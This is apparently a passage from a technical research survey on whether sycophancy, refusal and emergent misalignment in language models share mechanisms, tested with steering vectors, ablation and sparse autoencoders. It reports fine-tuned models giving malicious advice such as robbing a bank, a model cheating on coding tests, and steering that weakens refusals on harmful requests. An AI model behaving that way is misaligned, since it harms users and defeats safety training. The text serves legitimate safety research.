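Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, demonstrated the problem in a neural network that pronounces words through their meaning. The network has no component dedicated to concrete or abstract words, but damage could impair either kind more than the other. According to Malharin and colleagues' account, damage to connections from the spelling layer mostly harmed abstract words, while damage to connections that refine the meaning mostly harmed concrete ones. However, random damage to either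 pathway could produce either pattern.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with only a spelling layer and a meaning layer. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. Damage between the two layers usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage, some copies showed the opposite. Damage within the meaning layer caused disproportionate impairment only for concrete words. A researcher who picked two copies with opposite impairments from damage between the layers would have a double dissociation, even though both kinds of word used the same connections.

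Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, disputes how general this is. In very small networks, a single neuron can act as a module, and differences in word frequency can look like differences between kinds of word. Bullinaria argues that when such artefacts are controlled, networks that spread every task over all their units produce only single dissociations. He considers the conflict with Plaut largely a matter of terminology. The disagreement matters less under the definition used here, because a component that both kinds of word depend on is a shared mechanism even if damage to it affects one kind more.

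### Applying the argument to steering

In some ways, language models are better subjects than patients with brain injuries. Researchers can apply every intervention to the same model, on the same prompts and at any strength. They don't have to assume that two people's minds worked alike before their injuries, or that their brains didn't compensate afterwards.

But damage impairs a task only if the task depended, at least indirectly, on the damaged part, whereas steering can produce a behaviour in a way the model never ordinarily uses. Ablation is therefore closer to an injury than steering is. When Vennemeyer and colleagues removed each behaviour's directions from the activations, they could still detect the other behaviours in later layers. This shows that information about those behaviours remained, but not that the model still behaved as before. In another test, steering a behaviour remained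 selective after they had removed the directions for the other two.

Zhao and colleagues' results show at most a single dissociation, in which steering towards refusal changes refusals but not the model's judgement of harm, while steering towards harmfulness changes both. This resembles HM's case, with the judgement as the earlier stage. If the model also uses the harmfulness direction on ordinary requests, its answers about harm and its refusals share a mechanism, even though it represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

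In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiment, steering towards sycophantic agreement (agreeing with false claims) increased only that behaviour, and steering against genuine agreement (agreeing with true claims) reduced only that one. These effects don't form a cross-over, because both behaviours were more frequent after the first intervention than after the second. A single signal for agreeing would give the same result, since sycophantic agreement started near 0% and genuine agreement started at its maximum. Raising the signal would increase only sycophantic agreement, and lowering it would reduce only genuine agreement.

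The questions about misconceptions left more room for change. Steering towards sycophantic agreement gave 52.7% sycophantic and 6.3% genuine agreement, while steering towards genuine agreement gave 50.7% and 9.1%. Each kind of steering therefore produced more of its target behaviour than the other did, although the 2-point difference in sycophantic agreement could be due to chance if the two sets of answers were independent samples. Together with the near-orthogonal axes at layer 25, this pattern makes it unlikely that a single signal underlies both behaviours.

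### Two signals that both kinds of agreement use

Two shared signals could still explain the results. Suppose the model adds a vector $a$ to its activations when a reply agrees with the user and an orthogonal vector $t$ when the reply is correct. Genuine agreement then has the average activation $a + t$, sycophantic agreement has $a$, correct disagreement has $t$ and incorrect disagreement has neither. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives

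$$v_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a - t), \qquad v_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{2}{3}(a + t), \qquad \cos(v_{\text{syc}}, v_{\text{gen}}) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert t\rVert^2}$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the correctness signal $t$ is much shorter than the agreement signal $a$, and 0 when the two are equally long. The observed fall from 0.99 to 0.07 would mean that $a$ was about 14 times as long as $t$ in the early layers and 7% longer at layer 25. The later rise would follow if $t$ became shorter relative to $a$. The agreement signal could therefore be the same in both behaviours at every layer.

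Steering can also be selective in this model. Let $x$ and $y$ be the strengths of the agreement and correctness signals, and suppose the model repeats a true claim if $x + y$ is positive and a false claim if $x - y$ is positive.

| Intervention | $(x, y)$ | Score for a true claim | Score for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 3 | −1 |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |
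| Against genuine agreement | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Agreement signal ablated | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |

Each steering vector changes one behaviour and leaves the other unchanged. Ablating the agreement signal lowers both scores because both behaviours depend on it.

Contrastive prompts may produce this result because they select whatever distinguishes one behaviour from the rest. Here, that includes whether the reply is true, which is part of the definition of the two kinds of agreement. Researchers could test this explanation by building directions for agreement and correctness from the same prompts and ablating each one. The explanation doesn't apply to praise, which the study varied independently, so the evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger.

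Praise and agreement could still share a mechanism later in the model, as the refusal vectors shared a circuit. Only intervening on the later layers could reveal it.

### How small is no side effect?

A non-significant cross-effect may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find it. Ong and colleagues addressed this by estimating the smallest shift they could detect. An equivalence test goes further and asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin $m$, the largest side effect they would ignore. If $\hat\delta$ is the measured cross-effect and SE its standard error, they can claim equivalence at the usual 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

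$$-m < \hat\delta - 1.645\,\text{SE} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat\delta + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of the answers and the margin is 2 percentage points. Researchers would need about 10,700 independent answers with steering and another 10,700 without it to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero. If they instead compare the same prompts with and without steering, and only 5% of the outcomes change, about 1,070 prompts are enough.

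On the questions about misconceptions, steering towards genuine agreement raised sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. If we treat the two sets of 2,451 answers as independent, the 90% interval runs from −1.4 to 3.2, which includes a side effect as large as the target effect of 2.9 points. If steering changed only 5% of outcomes on the same prompts, the interval would be 0.2 to 1.6, so the side effect would be smaller than the target effect but probably not zero. Both intervals extend above 1 point, so neither calculation shows that the side effect is smaller than that.

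The margin should also reflect the size of the target effect, since a cross-effect of 1 point matters little when the target effect is 20 points but a lot when it is 3. A behaviour that already occurs 0% of the time cannot fall further, however many prompts are used, so a convincing test needs intermediate starting rates and steering in both directions.

### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found that vectors for general roles can reduce sycophancy about as much as a vector built specifically to reduce it. They took the role vectors from an existing library. Each is a model's average activation when playing a role minus its average activation as the default assistant. The purpose-built vector was the difference between the mean activations for sycophantic and honest answers to about 2,000 questions.

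The researchers steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. They measured sycophancy as the log probability of the matching answer minus that of the other, and tuned the steering strength on separate questions from the same collection. On average, the vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the targeted vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

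The ranking of the models depends on the measure. If we count how often the model chose the matching answer, the three roles lowered the rate in Gemma by an average of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the targeted vector. In Qwen, the roles lowered it by only 13.0 points, compared with 20.9. Random vectors had little effect in Gemma, but in Qwen, at the same strength as the roles, they lowered the log-probability measure by an average of 0.76, compared with 1.7 to 2.3 for the roles. Some of the apparent equivalence in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

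The role vectors' cosines with the targeted vector were below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the cosines for these three roles were zero or positive. The targeted vector points towards sycophancy, so if any overlap had the same effect as that vector, it should have made the model slightly more sycophantic. The roles' effect must therefore have come from the rest of their vectors. Kelkar and colleagues caution that this geometric difference doesn't show that later layers handle the vectors differently.

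The result doesn't necessarily contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, although a vector for general scepticism appears much less specific than their directions. A model can have many directions that change one behaviour, as G-W's code vectors showed, including some that don't affect another. Kelkar and colleagues tested whether different vectors reduce the same behaviour. They didn't systematically test whether the role vectors change praise or agreement with true claims, so their results don't show whether those vectors are selective.

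The two studies also measured different kinds of agreement. Philosophical questions have no agreed correct answer, so the distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement doesn't apply to them. In the model with two signals, the score for agreeing with an opinion would be just $x$. Lowering $x$ from 1 to −1 while $y$ stays at 2 would make the language model disagree with the opinion, but it would still accept true claims (a score of 1) and reject false ones (−3). This fits a small check by Kelkar and colleagues, in which Qwen answered correctly on all 16 factual claims when steered with the sceptic or judge vector. An AI reviewer graded the answers without being blinded to which vector had produced each one.

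Role vectors may also affect several separate behaviours at once. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier researchers could steer sycophancy as a whole because a direction built from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for each kind. Steering with the sceptic vector on their prompts, with starting rates that leave room for change, would help decide between these explanations. If agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims both fall while praise stays the same, a common agreement signal becomes more likely. If praise falls too, the vector probably changes something broader, such as how far the model defers to the user.

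## Sparse-autoencoder features shared between behaviours

A steering vector for a sceptical persona may contain several components, each of which changes a different behaviour. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can't separate these components. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can in principle help, because it splits an activation into features that researchers can inspect and steer one by one. If the same feature activates when a model declines to write malware and when it declines to describe a picture that isn't there, that feature may be part of a mechanism that both refusals share. Researchers have made claims of this kind about refusal and about models that misbehave broadly after narrow training.

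### Refusal features in 11 categories

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Some cover requests for help with crimes or hate speech. Others cover requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as transcribing a recording, or that leave out information the model needs. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means directions for different categories had cosines between −0.06 and 0.92. Directions from separate samples of the same category had an average cosine above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

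To see whether these directions have parts in common, the researchers used public SAEs with 16,384 features for three of Gemma's layers. They recorded which features were active at a single token, just before the answer. A feature's score for a category is the share of refused requests on which it was active minus the share of answered harmless requests on which it was active:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

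A feature that was active on 28 of 32 refused requests and 4 of 32 answered ones would score 0.75. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features. They report that nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists, and they call these a reusable core of refusal features. The remaining features are specific to one or a few categories.

These totals conflict with the study's pairwise comparisons of the lists. The number of features shared by all 11 lists can't exceed the number shared by any two, and the 11 lists together can't contain fewer distinct features than any two of them do.

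| Layer | Reported on all 11 lists | Smallest overlap of two lists | Reported on at least one list | Different features on those two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 878 | 787 | 1,180 | 1,213 |
| 20 | 893 | 767 | 1,171 | 1,233 |
| 31 | 882 | 731 | 1,230 | 1,269 |

At least one set of figures must be wrong or come from a different analysis. If the pairwise figures are right, the core has at most 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer, and between 207 and 359 features appear on only one list.

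### Overlap by chance

The study gives no chance level for the overlap of 731 out of 1,000. Two random lists of 1,000 from 16,384 features would share about 61, by the same calculation as for random circuits. This baseline is too low, because a feature that is never active at the chosen token can't get a positive score. If only 2,000 features are ever active there, the expected overlap rises to 500.

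Ties could raise the overlap further. Suppose only 250 features have a positive score in each category and most of the rest score exactly zero. Each list of 1,000 must then include 750 features that scored zero. If the ranking breaks ties by the features' numbers in the dictionary, these will be almost the same features in every list, so two categories with no refusal features in common would still share about 750 entries. Joad and colleagues don't say how they broke ties or how many features had positive scores.

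The number of shared features also has little relation to how similar the directions are. At layer 20, the directions for harmful requests from one dataset and for crimes from another have a cosine of 0.89, but their lists share only 789 features. The direction for treating the model as human and the one from a test of excessive refusal have a cosine of only 0.24, yet their lists share 936. If the lists mainly contained the features that make up each direction, we would expect the first pair to share more features than the second. Ten of the 11 categories also used the same pool of harmless requests, which can create common features just as a shared baseline creates similar directions.

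A control category unrelated to refusal, such as requests in French, would give a better estimate of chance overlap. Researchers would compare the French requests with the same harmless requests, rank the features in the same way and count how many appear on both the French list and a refusal list. If 750 do, the refusal lists show hardly any sharing beyond chance.

Ties at zero matter less at the top of the ranking. From the ten highest-scoring features in various samples, Joad and colleagues list seven that recur across categories and 13 that appear only in particular ones. The 13 include a feature for drawing portraits and landscapes and another for predictions tied to an exact date. The seven recurring features are better evidence of a shared core than the long lists are, although the result doesn't show what they represent.

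### Steering with the refusal features

Joad and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's ten highest-scoring features and steered with that average. They tested this on 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 65% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the category. Steering with randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

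The researchers conclude that the different categories act on a single refusal mechanism. But part of the resemblance is due to the high steering strength, since all vectors look alike once they make the model refuse nearly everything. At half the strength, the features for inappropriate topics raised refusals of unsuitable requests to 77%, while the refusal rate for harmless ones was 49%. With the features for unsupported requests, the two rates were 58% and 56%.

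The reasons Gemma gave for refusing also depended on the category. When the researchers steered it with the direction for unsupported requests, a judge model classified every refusal as citing Gemma's own limitations. With the direction for inappropriate topics, the judge classified every refusal as citing harm or ethics.

Ablating directions gave less support for a common core. In Gemma, ablating any one category's direction ended at most 14% of refusals in a pool drawn from all categories. This doesn't rule out a core, because ablating a direction with a cosine of 0.7 to it would leave 51% of the core's component in place. Directions built from a mixture of all 11 categories ended more refusals, an average of 35% to 46% in the three models over five random samples. The main results give 70% to 87% for a mixed direction, but these figures match the best of several ways of choosing the prompts.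 For Qwen, the best choice used only one of the four datasets.

Joad and colleagues say they intervene on directions to test relevance, not to establish causal mediation. The same caution applies to the features, because adding ten of them at once can make a model refuse even if none of them is necessary for an ordinary refusal.

### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on topics far from its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other topics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model trained on bad car advice suggested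 robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

The researchers looked for features that could explain why different kinds of bad training data have similar results:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that has not yet learned to act as an assistant.
2. They ran 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose across nine misaligned models.
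3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features.
4. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they found the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten strongest features.

The most effective feature was one called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments.

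A feature that connects bad car advice with advice to rob a bank should affect both. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they steered the original model towards the toxic persona, the answers in every bad-advice dataset became more probable and those in almost every good-advice dataset became less probable. Training on bad advice would therefore tend to strengthen the feature, which would lead to malicious answers to other questions.

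Other results show a looser connection. Steering towards the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. The toxic persona feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests than in a comparable honest model, yet the cheating model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues see this rise as a possible early warning, but it also means that higher activation isn't enough to produce the behaviour.

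Steering against a feature is also a weak test of whether a model depends on it. If the activation has a component of 3 along the feature's vector, ablation reduces that component to 0, but steering by −10 changes it to −7. That may push the model towards the opposite character, which could suppress misalignment even if the feature didn't cause it.

### Removing one model's direction from another

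In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, as Wang and colleagues describe it, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built a difference-in-means direction from one model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

This is stronger evidence than finding a feature active in all the models. A feature for menacing language would be active in every misaligned model because they all write menacing text, even if it didn't affect their answers. In that case, ablating it would leave the answers as malicious as before. The transfer between models also strengthens the evidence, because a direction computed from one model can't be fitted to another's peculiarities.

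But the fine-tuned models all started from the same model, so they share most of their computation. Suppose fine-tuning on medical advice raises the first coordinate of an activation, and fine-tuning on financial advice raises the second. If a later neuron sums the two coordinates and writes the result along $\hat v$, ablating $\hat v$ will make both models more aligned, even though training changed a different part of each. The transfer is therefore stronger evidence that the models share a later computation than that different training data teach the model the same thing.

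The models also answered the same evaluation questions. If most of these questions prompt fantasies of power or crime, the direction may represent only how a misaligned model answers such questions, and ablating it may do little to reduce bad advice elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, so the general direction may be partly a mixture of those.

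*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for features in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak characters (roles that users assign to get round a model's rules), sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. The recurrence of these themes suggests that the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o or on one SAE, though features with similar descriptions may still do different jobs in different models.

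### How an SAE can invent or hide sharing

A feature that is active during two behaviours may represent something much more general than either. For example, a feature for polite apologies would be active whether the model declines to write malware or says that it can't see a picture. Ablating it might remove the words "I'm sorry" and leave both refusals in place.

Feature 7137, one of Joad and colleagues' common features, may be of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 label each feature from the prompts that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 labelled feature 7137 as malware requests when given prompts about crimes, and as translating attached media when given unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues interpret this as one feature with several meanings. The feature could also have a single general meaning, such as "about to decline", that GPT-4 couldn't identify because each set of examples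 covered only one topic.

It is also unclear how far the toxic persona feature responds to role-play in general. Wang and colleagues showed that the feature is more active on prompts that give the model an unrestrained character to play than on other attempts to get round its rules. It was hardly active on ordinary instructions, but those didn't ask the model to play a character. Testing the feature on harmless role-play, such as answering as a kind librarian, would help separate the two explanations. Steering with the feature produced villainous answers, so role-play is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

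An SAE can also hide a shared mechanism by splitting one concept over several features. Suppose a model has one signal for danger, $g$, which it uses both to refuse weapons requests and to add warnings to medical answers. A large SAE may learn a feature for dangerous weapons and another for dangerous medicines:

$$d_1 = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,w, \qquad d_2 = 0.8\,g + 0.6\,m$$

where $w$ and $m$ are unit vectors for weapons and medicine, orthogonal to each other and to $g$. Refusals activate only the first feature and warnings only the second, so the overlap is zero, although both features contain the danger signal. Their cosine of 0.64 would reveal the connection.

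In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the dictionary vectors of another and found that many features in large SAEs are combinations of features from smaller ones. The ten features that Wang and colleagues selected may include an example, since four of them concern some form of sarcasm and have the most similar vectors of the ten. Counting these four separately could make two misaligned models look more different than they are.

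The dictionary may also lack the concept entirely. An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation, the error $e$. If the danger signal is in $e$, refusals and warnings could both depend on it without sharing any feature. Leask and colleagues found that adding certain features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed information.

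The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a chat model's activations, using text from a base model's training data, and that the SAEs didn't find the chat model's refusal direction. Wang and colleagues also trained their SAE on a base model's training text. The SAE evidently contained features relevant to misalignment, but it could have missed concepts that appeared only when GPT-4o learned to be an assistant.

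### Different dictionaries for the same model

Two behaviours can share features in one SAE but not in another, equally good SAE for the same model. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) during refusals and (1, 2) during warnings. An SAE with feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both activations exactly, using both features each time, so the behaviours share both features. An SAE with feature vectors (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) reconstructs both almost exactly, but it uses one feature for refusals and the other for warnings, so the behaviours share none.

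Which dictionary of features an SAE learns can depend on the random numbers that start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this random seed. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The features depended more on the seed in SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, the type Wang and colleagues used.

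If every feature had a 30% chance of reappearing with another seed, about three of ten features shared by two behaviours would be expected to reappear. Important features seem more likely to do so. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. A feature with as strong an effect as the toxic persona is therefore more likely than average to be stable, but confirming this would require a second SAE.

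Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a stable subspace, which each SAE divides up differently. The two dictionaries in the example above span the same plane, even though their features don't match. Researchers who fail to find a shared feature again should therefore compare the subspaces before concluding that the sharing was a coincidence.

### Ablating the shared feature

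Whatever the overlap, a claim that a feature is shared needs an experiment in which researchers ablate that feature alone and measure both behaviours. Many SAE ablations remove more than the chosen feature. In the procedure that Joad and colleagues describe, the SAE encodes the activation, the researchers set the chosen features to zero, and the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. For a single feature with vector $d_j$ and strength $z_j$, the result is

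$$h' = h - z_j d_j - e$$

so the model also loses the error $e$, which may contain part of the refusal signal. Subtracting only $z_j d_j$ avoids this. Alternatively, researchers can compare the result with a reconstruction in which no feature is set to zero.

Suppose ablating one feature lowers the rate of malware refusals from 95% to 50% and the rate of safety warnings from 80% to 40%, while the model still answers in French when asked. That feature is a good candidate for a shared mechanism. If another SAE has a feature with a similar vector and similar effects, the result doesn't depend on one SAE. If ablating the feature changes neither rate, it may still be part of the mechanism, because similar features can carry the same signal. Researchers would then have to ablate all the similar features together.

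Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did most of these checks for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but with subspaces instead of SAE features. Nadaf ran the same answers through the original model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics: code, medicine, finance and sport.

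The subspaces for different topics had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical. This is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces, but writing-style subspaces built in the same way overlapped even more, at 0.801. An overlap far above chance may therefore show only that the contrast was similar in every topic. Comparing the common persona subspace directly with the common style subspace is more useful, and their overlap was only 0.182.

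Nadaf also compared the activation shifts that fine-tuning caused in three models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on extreme sports. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the model. Using the theoretical chance level of 0.014 instead would have understated the baseline by a factor of about eight.

The interventions had large effects. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned across a broad set of questions.

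| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| None, after fine-tuning | 27.7% | – |
| Ablated throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model | up to 45.4% | no misalignment |

Ablating the subspace only after fine-tuning removed about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). This is the closest test of whether the finished model depends on the subspace. Much of the misalignment remained, either because it arises outside the subspace or because the ablation was incomplete. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions, but it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it disturbed the model less.

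Ablation throughout training also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn, lowering its score from 0.902 to 0.000. A shared mechanism would produce this result, but Nadaf points out that the narrow score came from the same alignment ratings as the broad one. Anything that makes all answers look better aligned would lower both scores, so the two results aren't independent.

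Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment in a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code by training it briefly on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5%, but it still wrote insecure code more often than a version retrained on secure code. At least part of the narrow behaviour can therefore survive when the broad misalignment has almost disappeared. The toxic persona feature's activation also fell, though not to its original level. To find out how much the two behaviours depend on this feature, researchers could ablate it in the insecure-code model, then count the security flaws in the model's code and its malicious answers to unrelated questions.

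## Testing whether a side effect passes through the refusal direction

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. A related question is how steering one behaviour changes another. Suppose steering towards sycophancy makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The sycophancy vector may point partly against the refusal direction and so weaken the model's refusal signal. The component of the activations along the refusal direction would then mediate the side effect. Researchers disagree about how much of the side effect this explains.

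### Overlap with the refusal direction

The case for overlap comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with difference-in-means vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, none of which explicitly concerns refusal. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests, either plainly worded or with wording that discourages refusals, and a judge model counted the unsafe answers. On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. The changes were larger with the altered wording, ranging from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase depending on the behaviour.

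For each vector, the researchers calculated how quickly unsafe answers increased with steering strength, and compared this rate to the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. Unsafe answers became more common with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and rarer with vectors that pointed along it. With one of the altered wordings, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variance in this rate in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. On plain requests, it explained 61% to 92% in all six models.

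Each of these correlations was calculated from nine vectors. The cosines also fell into two groups, one positive and one negative. This can produce a high correlation even if the cosine predicts nothing within either group.

To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the side effect, Li and colleagues removed that overlap from each steering vector before steering, just as ablation removes a component from an activation. The average size of the change in unsafe answers fell by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, with one of the altered wordings, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

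A component can predict most of the variation in a side effect between vectors and still account for little of the effect. Suppose every vector has a component of $x$ along the refusal direction and $4x$ along another direction that affects refusals equally strongly, where $x$ varies between vectors. The total effect is then proportional to $5x$, so the component along the refusal direction predicts it perfectly. Removing that component leaves 80% of the effect.

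Li and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remainder. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or later layers may recreate a refusal component from what is left of the vector. A later study, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), similarly concludes that no single known direction is enough to isolate the part of a vector that weakens safety.

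The figure of 11% to 25% is uncertain. Random increases and decreases don't cancel out in an average of absolute changes, so some of the remainder could be random variation, especially where the average change was only two or three answers in 100. On the other hand, removing a component shortens the vector. At a cosine of 0.5, the new vector would be 13% shorter, which could weaken its effect regardless of what the removed component represents. A fair comparison would scale the original vector down to the same length.

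### A different result in the same model

Ong and colleagues made a similar comparison with 46 to 51 of the vectors behind their cross-effect matrix. They measured each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on the judge's refusal score, then correlated the two. If overlap explained the side effects, the correlation should be clearly positive, but it was −0.22 in Gemma-3-4B, −0.13 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. The upper limits of the 95% intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rule out a moderate positive correlation but don't show that the correlation is zero.

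Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models can't fully explain their disagreement. In that model, Li and colleagues found correlations of −0.92 to −0.96 between overlap and unsafe answers, and the overlap account predicts a negative correlation. Even with nine vectors, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.92 is about −0.98 to −0.66, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

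The prompts are a more plausible reason. Ong and colleagues averaged the effect over six contexts, only one of which contains borderline-harmful requests, and a model is unlikely to refuse an ordinary coding question. They note that their prompts don't test resistance to attacks. Heavy caveats also raise their refusal score, so a vector that makes answers longer could increase the score without producing more refusals.

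The studies also used different vectors. Li and colleagues built theirs by contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions, many of them about an AI's goals and attitudes, while Ong and colleagues included many vectors for style, such as humour and the use of analogies. Testing each set of vectors on both kinds of prompt would show whether the vectors or the prompts explain the different results. If overlap predicts the effect of both sets on harmful requests, but of neither set on the broader prompts, the prompts are responsible. If overlap predicts the effect of only one set, whichever prompts are used, the difference comes from how the researchers chose or built the vectors.

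### Personality vectors and refusal

The relationship may also vary between models. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 25 personalities, based mostly on the Big Five traits, and measured unsafe answers on about 380 safety prompts. They either described the personality in the prompt or steered with trait vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, a conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest when the prompt described it. When steered toward the same personality, the model gave unsafe answers 82% of the time, more than with any other personality.

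The trait vectors' alignment with the refusal direction offers a partial explanation. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector pointed against the refusal direction more than any other trait vector, and only the neuroticism vector pointed along it, which fitted the results for single traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines had a similar pattern of signs, but the explanation did not account for the effects of combining traits, so Li, Yang and colleagues treat it as specific to Llama.

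The explanation could hardly be tested in two of the other models. In Gemma-3-27B, the rate of unsafe answers under steering stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% across personalities, leaving little variation for cosine similarity to predict. The rate in Llama ranged from 8.7% to 81.8%, but even there the single-trait evidence comes from only five trait vectors, because the high and low versions of a trait use the same vector with opposite signs.

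### Two routes to the same component

Steering can change the refusal component in two ways. The steering vector may already overlap with the refusal direction, or later layers may create a refusal component in response to the rest of the vector. Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the overlap before steering, which tests only whether that overlap matters.

A steering vector can be orthogonal to the refusal direction and still have its whole side effect pass through the refusal component. In the earlier toy model, a layer turns (3, 2) into (3, 5) by adding the first coordinate to the second. Suppose the second coordinate is the refusal component, and the model refuses if it ends up above 4. Steering with (−2, 0) before that layer gives (1, 3) instead of (3, 5), so the model complies, even though the vector has no overlap with the refusal direction to remove.

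Researchers can detect this by letting steering change everything except that component, which they hold at its unsteered value in the later layers. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, the corrected activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{steered}} + \big(\hat r \cdot h_{\text{unsteered}} - \hat r \cdot h_{\text{steered}}\big)\,\hat r$$

In the example, this changes (1, 3) to (1, 5), and the model refuses again. Researchers need to repeat the correction at every later layer, because a layer could otherwise recreate the change. They also need an unsteered value for each token, but the steered and unsteered answers no longer have matching tokens once they differ. One solution is to run the unsteered model on the steered answer so far before generating each new token, as Cheng and colleagues did when they froze attention scores.

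### A worked mediation test

The following numbers are invented.

| Condition | Refusal rate on harmful requests | Fall caused by steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90% | – |
| Steering | 60% | 30 points |
| Steering, refusal component held fixed | 84% | 6 points |
| Steering, random component held fixed | 61% | 29 points |

Holding the refusal component fixed prevents 24 of the side effect's 30 points, which supports the claim that most of the side effect depends on a change in that component. The remaining 6 points may pass through other directions. If removing the vector's overlap with the refusal direction prevents only 5 points, later layers probably create most of the change in the refusal component.

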